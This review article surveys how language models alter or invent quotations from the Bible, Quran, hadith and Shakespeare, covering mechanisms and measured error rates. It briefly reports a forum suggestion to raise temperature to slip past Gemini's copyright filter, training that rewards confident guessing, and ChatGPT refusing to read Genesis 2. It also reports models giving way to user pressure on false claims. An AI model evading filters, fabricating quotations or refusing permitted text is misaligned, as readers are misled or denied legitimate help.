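# Detecting Fabricated and Altered Quotations of Scripture and Classic Literature in Language Model Output

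## What it means for a model to misquote a text

A large language model may answer a question about fear with a Bible verse, including its chapter and verse number, or a question about ambition with four lines of *Macbeth*. The model misquotes when it presents words as the exact words of a source, but the source has different wording, has those words in a different place, or does not contain them at all. This definition does not cover how well the model explains the passage, since a model can quote a passage exactly and still explain it badly.

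A *claimed quotation* is any part of a model's output that is presented as verbatim through quotation marks, a reference or an introductory phrase ("as the Psalmist writes"). Checking it requires a *reference edition*, a specific published text such as the 1769 text of the King James Bible or the 1924 Cairo edition of the Quran.

A verse of the Quran is an *ayah*, and a chapter is a *surah*. A *hadith* is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did, made up of a text, the *matn*, and a chain of narrators, the *isnad*. In the first hadith of *Sahih al-Bukhari*, a ninth-century collection, the isnad lists six narrators, from al-Bukhari's teacher al-Humaydi back to the caliph Umar, and the matn opens with the statement that actions depend on intentions. A chatbot can reproduce the matn correctly and still name the wrong collection or narrators, which is a serious error because hadith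 scholars grade a report largely by its chain.

OpenAI counted about 70 million religion-related requests to ChatGPT a week between September 2025 and September 2026, 22 million of them about studying religious texts, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% of the total concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, and nearly half of the Christian requests were about Bible passages. In an August 2026 poll of 1,011 American adults, 15% of those who use AI had used it to study Scripture, according to NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026). Neither source reports how many of the replies contained a quotation.

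### How a model produces a verse

A language model working without tools contains a very large set of numbers, its weights, and no copy of the Bible of the kind a library or a phone app holds. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text. They have it predict each next *token* (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. It may pick the most likely token each time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

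In Psalm 23, the token "shepherd" will have a probability close to 1 after "The LORD is my", because the training text contains that phrase many times. The next words are less predictable, because the King James Version continues with "I shall not want" and the New International Version, a modern translation, with "I lack nothing", and both are common. The program produces one or the other based on the words so far and, where it draws at random, on chance, without checking the result against an edition.

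Under random drawing, the probability that a whole passage of $n$ tokens comes out exactly as the edition has it is a product:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid \text{prompt},\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If each correct token in a 30-token verse had a probability of 0.99, the whole verse would come out intact about 74% of the time. At 0.999 the figure is 97%. (These numbers are only an illustration, and for a very famous line the probabilities can be higher still.)

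Quotation marks in a printed book imply that an author, and perhaps an editor, looked at the source. A language model generates them the same way it generates the words between them, as tokens that tend to appear around text of a certain kind. It generates citations such as "John 3:16" and "(Quran 2:256)" this way too.

Max Marion, a machine-learning engineer interviewed for Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, said that models arrange words in the most statistically logical order and that truth is not part of the calculation. In the same article, the anthropologist Beth Singler called a chatbot "just a correlation machine" that remixes the words of its corpus. This describes the mechanism correctly, but "remixes" may give the wrong impression about famous passages. When thousands of copies of a verse agree, the statistically likely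 continuation is the exact wording, and the model reproduces the verse perfectly. The same process also produces incorrect verses, which look like correct ones on the screen.

Many chatbots can now search the web or fetch a verse from a database before they answer, which is called *retrieval*. The fetched text becomes part of the model's input, but the model usually still writes out the quotation token by token, unless the surrounding software pastes in the stored text directly.

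### Why canonical texts suit checking, and why exactness matters

A quotation from a canonical text is much easier to check than most factual claims in a chatbot's reply, which require someone to find evidence, judge its quality and decide whether it supports the claim. The wording within a given edition is fixed, and passages are easy to find because they are numbered by chapter and verse in the Bible, by surah and ayah in the Quran, and by act, scene and line in Shakespeare. Anyone can get the editions, and many are free in digital form. Much of the check therefore consists of comparing the quotation with the source text, character by character.

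These texts are also finite, so a program can quickly compare a sentence with every verse and establish that none has that wording. The King James Bible without the Apocrypha has 31,102 verses, and the Quran has 6,236 in the usual count. Hadith are harder to check because there are many collections, the same report often appears in several wordings, and the numbering differs between editions. The works of a prolific modern author are even harder to check.

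A single wrong word can matter to readers of these texts. For Muslims, the Arabic Quran is the speech of God, which they recite verbatim in daily prayer, and many regard a translation as an explanation of its meaning and not as the Quran itself. Under Jewish law, a Torah scroll with a missing letter is unfit for public reading until a scribe repairs it. Small changes can also badly distort the meaning. In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of the commandment on adultery, and the Crown fined them £300. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, count misquoted verses and misattributed hadiths among the minor errors that can spread misinformation and cause spiritual or even physical harm. The stakes are lower with Shakespeare, but a critic's argument about a word, or a student's scansion of a line, fails if the word is not in the play.

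### The kinds of result

Checking a quotation against its source can have different outcomes, and not every difference from the source is an error. The table gives an example of each outcome. The Quran, hadith and Maimonides examples come from real chatbot output. The others are familiar human misquotations or simple invented examples.

| Result | What the source has | What the claimed quotation has |
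|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | Psalm 23:1, King James Version: "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want." | The same words and punctuation |
| Spelling or punctuation only | The same verse | "The Lord is my shepherd, I shall not want." |
| Omission | Proverbs 16:18, King James Version: "Pride goeth before destruction, and an haughty spirit before a fall." | "Pride goeth before a fall." |
| Word substitution | *Hamlet*, act 5: "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him, Horatio" | "Alas, poor Yorick! I knew him well" |
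| Conflation | John 3:16: "only begotten Son, that whosoever believeth" (King James); "one and only Son, that whoever believes" (New International) | "one and only Son, that whosoever believeth" |
| Misattribution | The verse on compulsion in religion is Quran 2:256 | "There is no compulsion in religion", with the reference Quran 2:62 |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | *Sahih al-Bukhari* 1166: "he should offer a two-rak'ah prayer" | "you must approach Allah through Prayer" |
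| Fabrication | No such passage | A sentence under the name of Maimonides |
| Genuine variant | *Hamlet*, act 1, Second Quarto: "this too too sallied flesh" | "this too too solid flesh", as in the First Folio |

Omission, substitution and conflation are all forms of *alteration*, in which the passage is identifiable but the model has changed, dropped or added words. In a conflation, every phrase may be genuine on its own. The phrases can also come from two passages in one translation, as when the model inserts a line from Luke's version of the Lord's Prayer into Matthew's.

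Differences in spelling and punctuation may look harmless, but someone has to decide before the comparison starts whether to count them. For example, the King James Bible prints "LORD" in capitals where the Hebrew has the divine name, so quoting it as "Lord" loses information that some readers want. A checker can still reasonably ignore that difference.

The Quran and hadith examples come from the verification logs that Mushtaq and colleagues published. They asked three systems to write an essay on each of 50 blog post titles from established Islamic sites. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Ansari AI (a chatbot that retrieves Quran and hadith passages), and Fanar (a model developed in Qatar). OpenAI's o3 then checked the references, using tools to fetch verses and search the web, and marked each one confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted.

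The prayer example shows why paraphrase needs its own category. The hadith tells a person considering an undertaking to pray two units and then say a specific supplication. The essay turned this into general advice to pray when undecided. That would be passable as a summary, but the essay put it in quotation marks without a reference, so a reader would take the words for the Prophet's. The checker marked it partially confirmed because it matched the hadith in concept but not in wording.

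Fabrication is the most serious result and often the hardest to prove. The online magazine Brewminate quotes a rabbi named Fixler, who said of a chatbot's quotation from the medieval Jewish scholar Maimonides that "as best I can tell, it made up that quote". He was right to hedge, because Maimonides wrote a great deal in Arabic and Hebrew, and an English sentence could be a loose translation of a line nobody has checked. The logs of Mushtaq and colleagues contain a similar case, a sentence attributed to the twentieth-century writer Abul A'la Mawdudi. The checker did not find it in commonly available editions of two of his books and left it as unverified. When an author wrote a lot, a checker can usually establish only that a quotation was not found, but a full search of the Quran or the Bible can settle whether a quotation appears in a particular edition.

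A genuine variant is wording that differs from the reference edition but appears in another recognised edition. A checker with only the Second Quarto of *Hamlet* would wrongly mark "solid flesh" as a substitution.

### Right words, right reference, right passage

People often confuse three questions about a quotation: whether its words match the source, whether the reference gives their correct location, and whether the passage is relevant to the writer's point. A reply can get any of these right and the others wrong.

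One of the Fanar essays fails on relevance because it cited Quran 2:282 to support the claim that men and women have equal capacity to give testimony. That verse exists and deals with witnesses, but it concerns financial transactions and does not support the claim. The citation's link went to a different verse, 65:2, which concerns divorce. As logged, the error did not involve altered wording, so a program that compared strings would not have caught it.

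The compulsion verse was cited with the wrong number, and its wording may be wrong too. The essay quoted it as "There is no compulsion in religion. The right course is clear from the wrong." The checker fetched 2:256 in Muhammad Asad's translation, which begins "There shall be no coercion in matters of faith", and recorded that the text matched. The sense matches, but most of the words differ. The quotation's first sentence appears word for word in Marmaduke Pickthall's 1930 translation. Its second is close to the Saheeh International translation, which has "has become clear" instead of "is clear". Unless another published translation has exactly this pair of sentences, the quotation is a conflation as well as a misattribution, and the log entry records only the wrong verse number.

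In a different kind of error, the same essay cited "To you your religion, to me mine" as Quran 29:46, although the line is a recognisable rendering of Quran 109:6. The reference is wrong and, depending on the translation, some words may be altered. The checker looked up 29:46, found a verse about how to argue with the People of the Scripture, and noted that the phrase was not there at all. A checker who searches only the cited verse might therefore mistake a wrong reference for a fabrication, which a search of the whole Quran would prevent.

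Checking a quotation against an edition can show whether its words and reference are correct, but judging its relevance requires a reader who understands both the passage and the argument. A score that combines all three is therefore hard to interpret. Mushtaq and colleagues graded each essay's use of citations from 1 to 5, and the logs behind the grades record wrong verse numbers, overstated legal rulings and links that the essay never used, so a low grade does not show how often the quoted words were wrong.

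Surveys of public concern have a similar limit. Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* reports that 94% of American Protestant pastors, 83% of practicing Christians and 74% of all US adults worry about AI misinterpreting scripture. Barna, a polling firm that specialises in religion, did the fieldwork in November and December 2025 and released the results on 25 August 2026, according to Baptist Press' *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026). These figures measure concern about meaning, and people who have that concern may never have considered that AI could get the wording of a verse wrong.

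Some users check a chatbot's answers against the book itself. Brent Hill, a retired audiologist near Dallas, told NPR that he does not accept AI's answers without checking them against the Bible. The preacher who writes the blog From Fear to Faith advises the same, and warns that chatbots can misquote a verse, cite one with quite different content or make up a reference. Looking up the cited passage exposes a wrong reference immediately but is less reliable for checking wording. Most King James quotations, even accurate ones, will not match the New International Version. A reader who turns to Quran 2:62 and finds nothing about compulsion may well conclude, wrongly, that the chatbot invented the line.

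## Why language models alter and invent well-known passages

The same model may quote Psalm 23 perfectly, change two words in a less familiar psalm and attribute an invented sentence to Maimonides. There are several plausible causes, and some have much stronger evidence than others. Researchers have measured in detail how models memorise text, but they still mostly infer the effects of copyright filters and of having several translations of one verse in the training data.

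### Uneven memorisation

A model has *memorised* a passage when it gives the exact wording a very high probability. Researchers test for this by *extraction*, in which they prompt the model with the words before a passage and see whether it produces the passage. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They took 100-token stretches of text, starting a new one every ten characters, and computed the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce the last 50 exactly.

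The team calculated this without generating any text. A single pass over the real passage gives the model's probability for each correct token, and multiplying all 50 gives the probability of the whole suffix. The team counted a suffix as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because 50 tokens at 90% each come to only about 0.5%, and text the model has never seen scores far lower. In a novel that came out after the models' training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations came near the threshold.

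Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) had memorised about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from the full collection, but effectively all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

A control experiment in the same paper used Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books and so should have reproduced nothing from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It still reproduced four short regions, all of them famous quotations that also appear widely online, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models all memorised the same two regions, both of which contain much-quoted lines. A model can therefore memorise a famous sentence but little of the text around it.

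With real books, it is hard to tell whether a model memorises a passage because it is famous, simply worded or often repeated. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated these factors by choosing passages at random and inserting them into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Memorisation rose with the number of copies. It was weaker when the training data contained 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and the larger of two model sizes needed fewer copies to memorise a passage. When the team inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had lost them. Whether a passage came from a popular or an obscure book made almost no difference.

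That last result helps explain some observational findings. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models reproduce popular works verbatim more often, and *OWL* (2025) found high recall for *Alice in Wonderland* and almost none for less prominent books. Models probably recall famous works better because those works are copied more often. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini translate the Greek physician Galen. The rarer a passage's technical terms, the worse the translation, with a correlation of −0.97. But two very bad passages account for much of the variation, and translation is a different task from quotation.

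Repetition may not fully explain memorisation. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) examined passages that a model had memorised after only a few exact repeats, and legal and liturgical texts appeared repeatedly among them. The paper's statistical tests did not support the obvious explanation that the same words occur elsewhere in the data, split into different tokens.

A chatbot will probably quote John 3:16 more reliably than a verse from the genealogies in 1 Chronicles, and either more reliably than a hadith from a minor collection, but this is an inference from extraction tests, which differ from ordinary use. In these tests, researchers supply the true words leading up to the passage, while a user usually supplies only a reference or a topic. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.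 A model may therefore have memorized a verse and still fail to reproduce it in response to a short request. Cooper and colleagues also tested models that simply continue a text, without the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

### Errors that accumulate with length

A model has many chances to make a mistake, even when it reproduces a passage it has memorised well. The table extends the earlier calculation from a 30-token verse to a 600-token chapter, assuming that every correct token has the same probability.

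| Probability of each correct token | 30-token verse exact | 600-token chapter exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 55% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 94% |

At 0.999, users will rarely see a mistake in a single verse, but they will see one in almost half of the chapters they request.

These figures assume that every token is independent and has the same chance of being correct. In practice, each token's probability depends on the words before it and varies a lot. Most words in a famous verse are close to certain, and only a few are in doubt. If 29 tokens are certain and one has a 50% chance of being correct, the model gets the whole verse right half the time. An error also affects what follows, because the model continues from its own wrong word. That word may lead into a different translation, or the next familiar phrase may return the text to the original wording.

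The calculation also assumes that the model samples tokens randomly. A model that always picks the most likely token will normally produce the same text every time, so it will get a particular verse either always right or always wrong.

Evidence on whether quotations become less accurate with length is mixed. Given only the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B generated the whole book almost exactly, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues obtained this result with a deterministic search for the most probable text. A long quotation can clearly stay accurate if the model has memorised the text strongly enough. But *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that commercial models often reproduced part of a first chapter nearly verbatim and then departed from the true text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced two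 entire novels nearly verbatim. Accumulating errors could explain the departures, but so could the training data, since opening chapters probably have more copies online than later ones.

### Competing versions of one passage

Many well-known verses, like the opening of Psalm 23, continue differently across translations, so the model divides its probability between the versions.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement, using *The Great Gatsby*. It reports both the probability of the exact suffix and the total probability of the continuations found within five token edits of it. For one passage, Llama 1 13B gave the exact wording a probability of 14.3%. Taking the most likely token at each step produced a slightly different text, with a probability of 14.8%. All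 the near-exact versions had a combined probability of at least 71.6%. With random sampling, the model would therefore produce something recognisable as Fitzgerald's passage about seven times in ten and his exact words about one time in seven.

The larger Llama 2 70B had no chance of reproducing 1,289 stretches of the novel exactly, but it could still reproduce them nearly exactly. The chance was zero, not just tiny, because the sampling method considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Many of the alterations were trivial, such as a space after a dash or minor changes in spelling or syntax. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the variation may reflect training on multiple editions.

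There is better evidence that similar texts reinforce each other. For *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) invented sequences of 100 tokens and put each one in a small model's training data along with nine copies that had some tokens replaced. They then tried to tell from the model's probabilities which sequences it had been trained on. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 when the nine copies were identical to the original, 0.87 when each had four tokens replaced, and 0.68 when each had 32 replaced. A sequence that appeared only once scored 0.59. By analogy, the King James Version, its later revisions and slightly inaccurate quotations of it in sermons should strengthen a model's memory of the words they share.

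The remaining question is which wording a model writes where translations differ. Shilov and colleagues measured whether the model had seen a sequence, but did not check which wording it would write. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted only one of each pair, and tested whether the model came to prefer it, so the two wordings never competed. The idea that translations interfere with each other is therefore still an inference, though a strong one, and it would explain conflations such as the blended John 3:16.

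Another result from *Hubble* suggests the same thing. Given only a person's name, the larger model trained on many paraphrases of invented biographies was better at supplying that person's details than a model trained on exact copies, when each biography appeared often enough. If the same holds for scripture, a model trained on thousands of retellings of a parable could learn the story well but its exact wording poorly.

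*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) provides at most weak evidence for this. The one fable that none of its three models reproduced exists in many variants, but it may also be rare in the training data. The study used only four fables and scored plots.

Developers could make the competition worse by cleaning their training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), removing repeated text cut memorised output about tenfold, and many developers now do this. The methods catch identical text better than near-copies. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in The Pile, a widely used training collection, also had a near-copy differing by no more than four tokens. A developer could therefore delete most of the identical copies of a psalm and keep the variants. None of these papers measured how that affects quotations.

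### Misquotations that are more familiar than the original

If the wrong version of a line is more common in the training text than the right one, the most probable continuation is the wrong one, and a model that memorises better will make the mistake more reliably. For example, people often shorten "the love of money is the root of all evil" (1 Timothy 6:10, King James Version) to "money is the root of all evil". They also often remember a lion dwelling with the lamb in Isaiah 11:6, where the animal is a wolf, and attribute "God helps those who help themselves" to the Bible, which does not contain it.

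*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested this kind of error with 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods, 16 of them about misquotations. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of all the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Two later papers printed answers to the misquotation items, and both tested ways to make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activity while it answered. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), the unadjusted model attributed "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington, though the line comes from his biographer Mason Locke Weems. It also attributed a sentence by George Santayana to Plato. The adjustment changed four of the 16 answers from false to true and two from true to false.

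*Truth Forest* (2023) reported eight corrections out of 16, but at least two of the corrected answers are false. Asked what Darth Vader says to Luke in *The Empire Strikes Back*, Llama 2-Chat originally answered "I am your father", which lacks only the opening "No". The corrected answer was that Vader "does not say anything to Luke". Another corrected answer was that Neil Armstrong said no specific words on the moon. Both answers avoid the popular misquotation by denying that there was a quotation. A model's score on these items can therefore rise without the model getting better at quoting.

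This evidence comes from old models and very few questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, agree that models copy errors from their training text, and add that later training reduces common misconceptions. People also write articles correcting the best-known misquotations, so a current model's training text probably includes the corrections too. Lesser-known errors, such as a dropped word that nobody has written about, may be harder to remove.

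In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers to factual questions named something more popular than the right answer. The same tendency would lead a model to credit an obscure epigram to Shakespeare or Twain, but the study did not test quotations.

### A style that is easy to imitate

The causes described so far explain altered passages better than invented ones, because an invented passage has no original that the model could have memorised badly.

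Kalai and colleagues offer a general account of such output by comparing writing a correct statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is correct. They prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. Judging is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. For facts without a pattern, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

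A model can learn the style of the King James Bible, such as verbs ending in "-eth" and sentences beginning "And it came to pass", from any part of the text. The wording of a particular verse mostly follows no pattern, so the model cannot work out what Psalm 87 says from the other psalms. If it has not memorised the verse, it still has to produce a next token, and tokens in the right style are the likely ones. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theory with birthdays and dissertation titles, and applying it to scripture is an inference.

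Language models can write in the style of scripture. Tietz reported for Fox News that ChatGPT produced a fake Gospel passage on request in 2023, which angered some Christians. Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025), in *The Xeno Sutra*, had OpenAI's o3 model compose a fictional Buddhist scripture, which opens with the traditional "Thus have I heard" and then brings in the Planck scale and an Egyptian hieroglyph. They remark that it does not read like traditional scripture, but their prompt had asked for "linguistic invention and alien beauty". They generated four different sutras from that prompt and picked the most striking.

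Readers cannot count on noticing an imitation. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), which examined imitations of Whitman and Wordsworth among others, says that people find it increasingly hard to tell imitations from the originals unaided, although statistical measures of style can often distinguish them. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also cites studies in which human readers failed to spot imitations, but says it is contested how well imitations fool authorship-checking software.

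In all these cases someone had asked for an imitation. The cases show that the model can write imitations that may fool readers, but not how often it produces one when a user wants a real verse.

### Requests that call for a quotation, and training that rewards one

No Bible verse says that God never gives us more than we can handle; the nearest is 1 Corinthians 10:13, which is about temptation. If a user asks which verse says it, a good answer has to reject the premise. A model that accepts the premise has to invent a quotation or alter a real verse to fit.

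*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), the closest experiment on this, tested whether models would accept false claims that a user pressed on them, even claims they had earlier identified as false. Claude resisted strongly, GPT and Grok moderately, and Gemini and DeepSeek weakly. This ranking of 2025 models has probably changed, but pressure from users still works on some models much more than on others.

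Training can add to the problem by rewarding guesses. Developers compare and tune models with standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of getting a verse's wording right earns 0.6 points on average by quoting it and zero by declining. Even with a 5% chance, quoting scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine were graded this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar bias in training on human ratings, where raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

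Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. The model with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average by quoting the verse, so it should decline. A high threshold seems right for exact quotation, since a reader can look the verse up and a false one may do harm.

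The argument about scoring is simple and hard to dispute. But it is unclear how much scoring contributes to misquotation, because models also receive training meant to make them admit ignorance. It would be useful to ask a model the same questions with and without a demand for exact words and count the false quotations in each set, but none of these papers reports such an experiment.

### Filters against copyrighted text

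The King James Version is old enough to be freely copied in most countries, but the New International Version and the English Standard Version are still under copyright. Some providers try to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted text at length.

Google's Gemini can break off an answer and return the code "RECITATION". In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Halas quotes the documentation as saying that this happens when the content may violate copyright. Halas was trying to translate pages from their own website. The reply was that developers cannot bypass the check but can raise the *temperature*, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. That may avoid the filter by making the wording less exact, but it would also make quotations less accurate.

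The filter also blocks text that anyone may copy without permission. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee reports encountering it with public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration website. None of these posts concerns scripture, and in each the filter stopped the output without changing any words.

There is one informal test involving the Bible. Beliefnet (2026) republished a Christian Post article about the voice version of ChatGPT, which had refused to read Genesis 2 aloud in a viral video. When the newspaper tried it, the chatbot declined every passage, citing copyright, unless the user asked for the King James Version. That result fits a copyright rule well, but the video fits less well because the chatbot read Genesis 1 and 3 without trouble and gave only its "guidelines" as the reason for refusing chapter 2. Both explanations came from the chatbot, and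 a model's account of its own rules can be wrong.

A model trained to avoid reproducing a modern translation might reword a verse but keep the quotation marks. This alteration would be hard to notice because readers expect modern translations to differ. This remains a conjecture. In the Christian Post's trial, ChatGPT instead offered a summary of the chapter and labelled it as a summary.

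## How often models misquote scripture and classic literature

In published counts, the share of faulty quotations ranges from about 7% for a small Anthropic model reciting the King James Bible to more than 99% for a small Meta model quoting hadiths in Arabic. The counts cover different texts and models and use different definitions of an error, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

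### Quran verses and hadiths

The most thorough count comes from a competition for software that detects false quotations in Arabic. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) collected realistic errors for the competition by giving six models 251 questions about Islam, on subjects from law to the interpretation of the Quran. The prompt asked for evidence from the Quran and the hadith. Five models answered from memory. The sixth retrieved passages first, so its score does not measure recall.

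Three specialists in Arabic and Islamic studies highlighted every passage in the answers that was presented as a verse or hadith, and labelled it correct or incorrect. They checked verses against the traditional spelling of the Quran, and hadiths against the six collections that Sunni Muslims regard as most reliable. For each incorrect quotation, they wrote out the complete correct text, or "Wrong" if they could not determine a valid correction.

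Under the annotation rules, a quotation is incorrect if it contains a single error or leaves out part of the verse or hadith. Arabic can show short vowels with small marks called diacritics, which most modern texts omit. A wrong diacritic counts as an error, but missing ones do not. The annotators did not have to check verse or hadith numbers, so a correctly quoted verse with the wrong number could be marked correct.

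The table gives results for the five models that answered from memory, all small by current standards, with 7 to 13 billion weights. ALLaM and Jais are Arabic-focused models, and a third model is the Fanar team's adaptation, made in Qatar, of Google's Gemma 2. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 are general models.

| Model | Verses quoted | Verses correct | Hadiths quoted | Hadiths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
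| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted by Fanar | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

Llama 3.1 8B produced 1,361 quotations, of which 41 were correct. It quoted more hadiths than any model except ALLaM, and only three were correct. Qwen3-8B was nearly as inaccurate, but it quoted only 55 hadiths in answers of similar length, so its readers would have seen far fewer false ones.

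ALLaM's respectable per-quotation score looks worse when errors are counted per answer. A typical ALLaM answer contained four or five verses and two or three hadiths, and 442 of its quotations were wrong in total, or about 1.8 per answer. Someone who asked it a question would therefore usually get at least one good quotation and quite possibly a bad one too.

Counting incomplete quotations as incorrect probably makes these numbers look worse than a reader would judge them. Preachers and scholars often quote only the phrase that bears on their point. Quran 2:282 fills about a page in many printed editions, and a model that accurately quoted one sentence from it would be marked incorrect.

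Accurate excerpts marked as incorrect probably do not account for most of the errors. In the part of the test data that Mubarak and colleagues set aside for correction, about 67.5% of the incorrect quotations had no valid correction, whereas an accurate excerpt can be corrected to the full verse. At most a third of the errors in that sample were therefore excerpts or recognisable alterations, and the rest were presumably invented or too garbled to trace. However, the sample mixes all six models, and the share with no valid correction may be much lower for ALLaM than for Llama.

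All five models did worse on hadiths than on Quran verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the Quran being short and standardised, while the hadith collections are far larger and more variable. This fits the earlier evidence on memorisation, because a hadith probably has fewer copies online than a Quran verse, and those copies may follow different narrators' wordings. The completeness rule also affects hadiths more, because many of them set a scene before the Prophet speaks, and a writer who wants only his sentence will leave the scene out.

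Only one annotator labelled each answer, so some labels will be wrong. The organisers reviewed the development and test answers several times, but these make up only about 30% of the data. The prompt asked for evidence, and without that request the same models might have quoted less often and more accurately.

### Bible verses

The largest count for the Bible comes from Bible Bench, a test run by one person and described in the newsletter post *Why Pastors Should Not Outsource Sermons to AI*. The writer, who signs himself Scott, asked three models for King James verses and compared 27,035 replies with a stored text. He calls the results preliminary. He and his wife paid for the test, and he chose the models for their speed and low price. Each of the three companies also sells larger models.

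Bible Bench reports the share of verses that match exactly and an average "fidelity". The post does not define fidelity, but one example has an edit distance of 84 characters and a fidelity of 39.13%. Those numbers fit the formula 1 − (edit distance ÷ text length) for a text of 138 characters.

The two measures together show how bad the faulty verses were. If exact verses have a fidelity of 100%, a model with an average fidelity $\bar f$ and a share $m$ of exact verses has, on its inexact verses alone, an average fidelity of

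$$1-\frac{1-\bar f}{1-m}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Model | Exact verses | Average fidelity, all verses | Average fidelity, inexact verses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.15% | 99.21% | 88% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.73% | 93.85% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 59.99% | 94.96% | 87% |

GPT-5 mini got fewer verses wrong than Gemini, but its faulty verses were further from the King James text. A missing comma in a verse of 130 characters would leave a fidelity above 99%, so averages of 81% to 88% mean that many of the errors involved words. (A few completely wrong verses can pull an average down a long way, so most of the faulty verses may have been closer than this.)

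Scott reaches the same conclusion with a weaker argument. In a sample of 5,000 verses, removing punctuation improved the scores of only 6.38%, and he infers that the overwhelming majority of the errors were in the words. But the sample seems to include verses that were already exact, whose scores could not improve. About a quarter of all the verses in the test were inexact. If the same was true of the sample, punctuation played a part in roughly a quarter of the inexact verses, a non-negligible minority.

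In the strangest error in the test, Gemini was asked for 2 John and returned material from 3 John, another very short letter near the end of the New Testament. Scott noticed because the name Gaius appeared in the first verse. Only four of the letter's 13 verses (30.77%) matched. Both letters open with "The elder unto the", but 2 John continues with "elect lady" and 3 John with "wellbeloved Gaius". If a model produces "wellbeloved" at that point, the rest of 3 John becomes the natural continuation. A reader without a Bible at hand has little chance of catching the error, because the text is genuine scripture in the wrong place.

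An older and much smaller test shows how much the choice of verse matters. In December 2024, eleven models answered the same six prompts about the Bible. Ten of them reproduced John 3:16 in the New International Version, but only three reproduced Obadiah 1:16 in the same translation. All eleven could say where the Bible speaks of the earth being filled with the knowledge of God's glory. Ten reproduced all 23 verses of Romans 6 in the King James Version, though some of those ten had failed on a single verse elsewhere. Models of that generation evidently had more trouble with obscure passages than with long ones.

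Some of the wrong answers also mix wording from different translations. Llama 3.3 70B gave John 3:16 with "his one and only begotten Son", which combines the New International and King James wordings. In Obadiah, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that the nations will "drink and swallow", as in the English Standard Version, but the requested translation has "drink and drink". Six prompts with one published answer each are too few to estimate a rate, but the test shows that these models, now two years old, conflated translations in response to ordinary requests.

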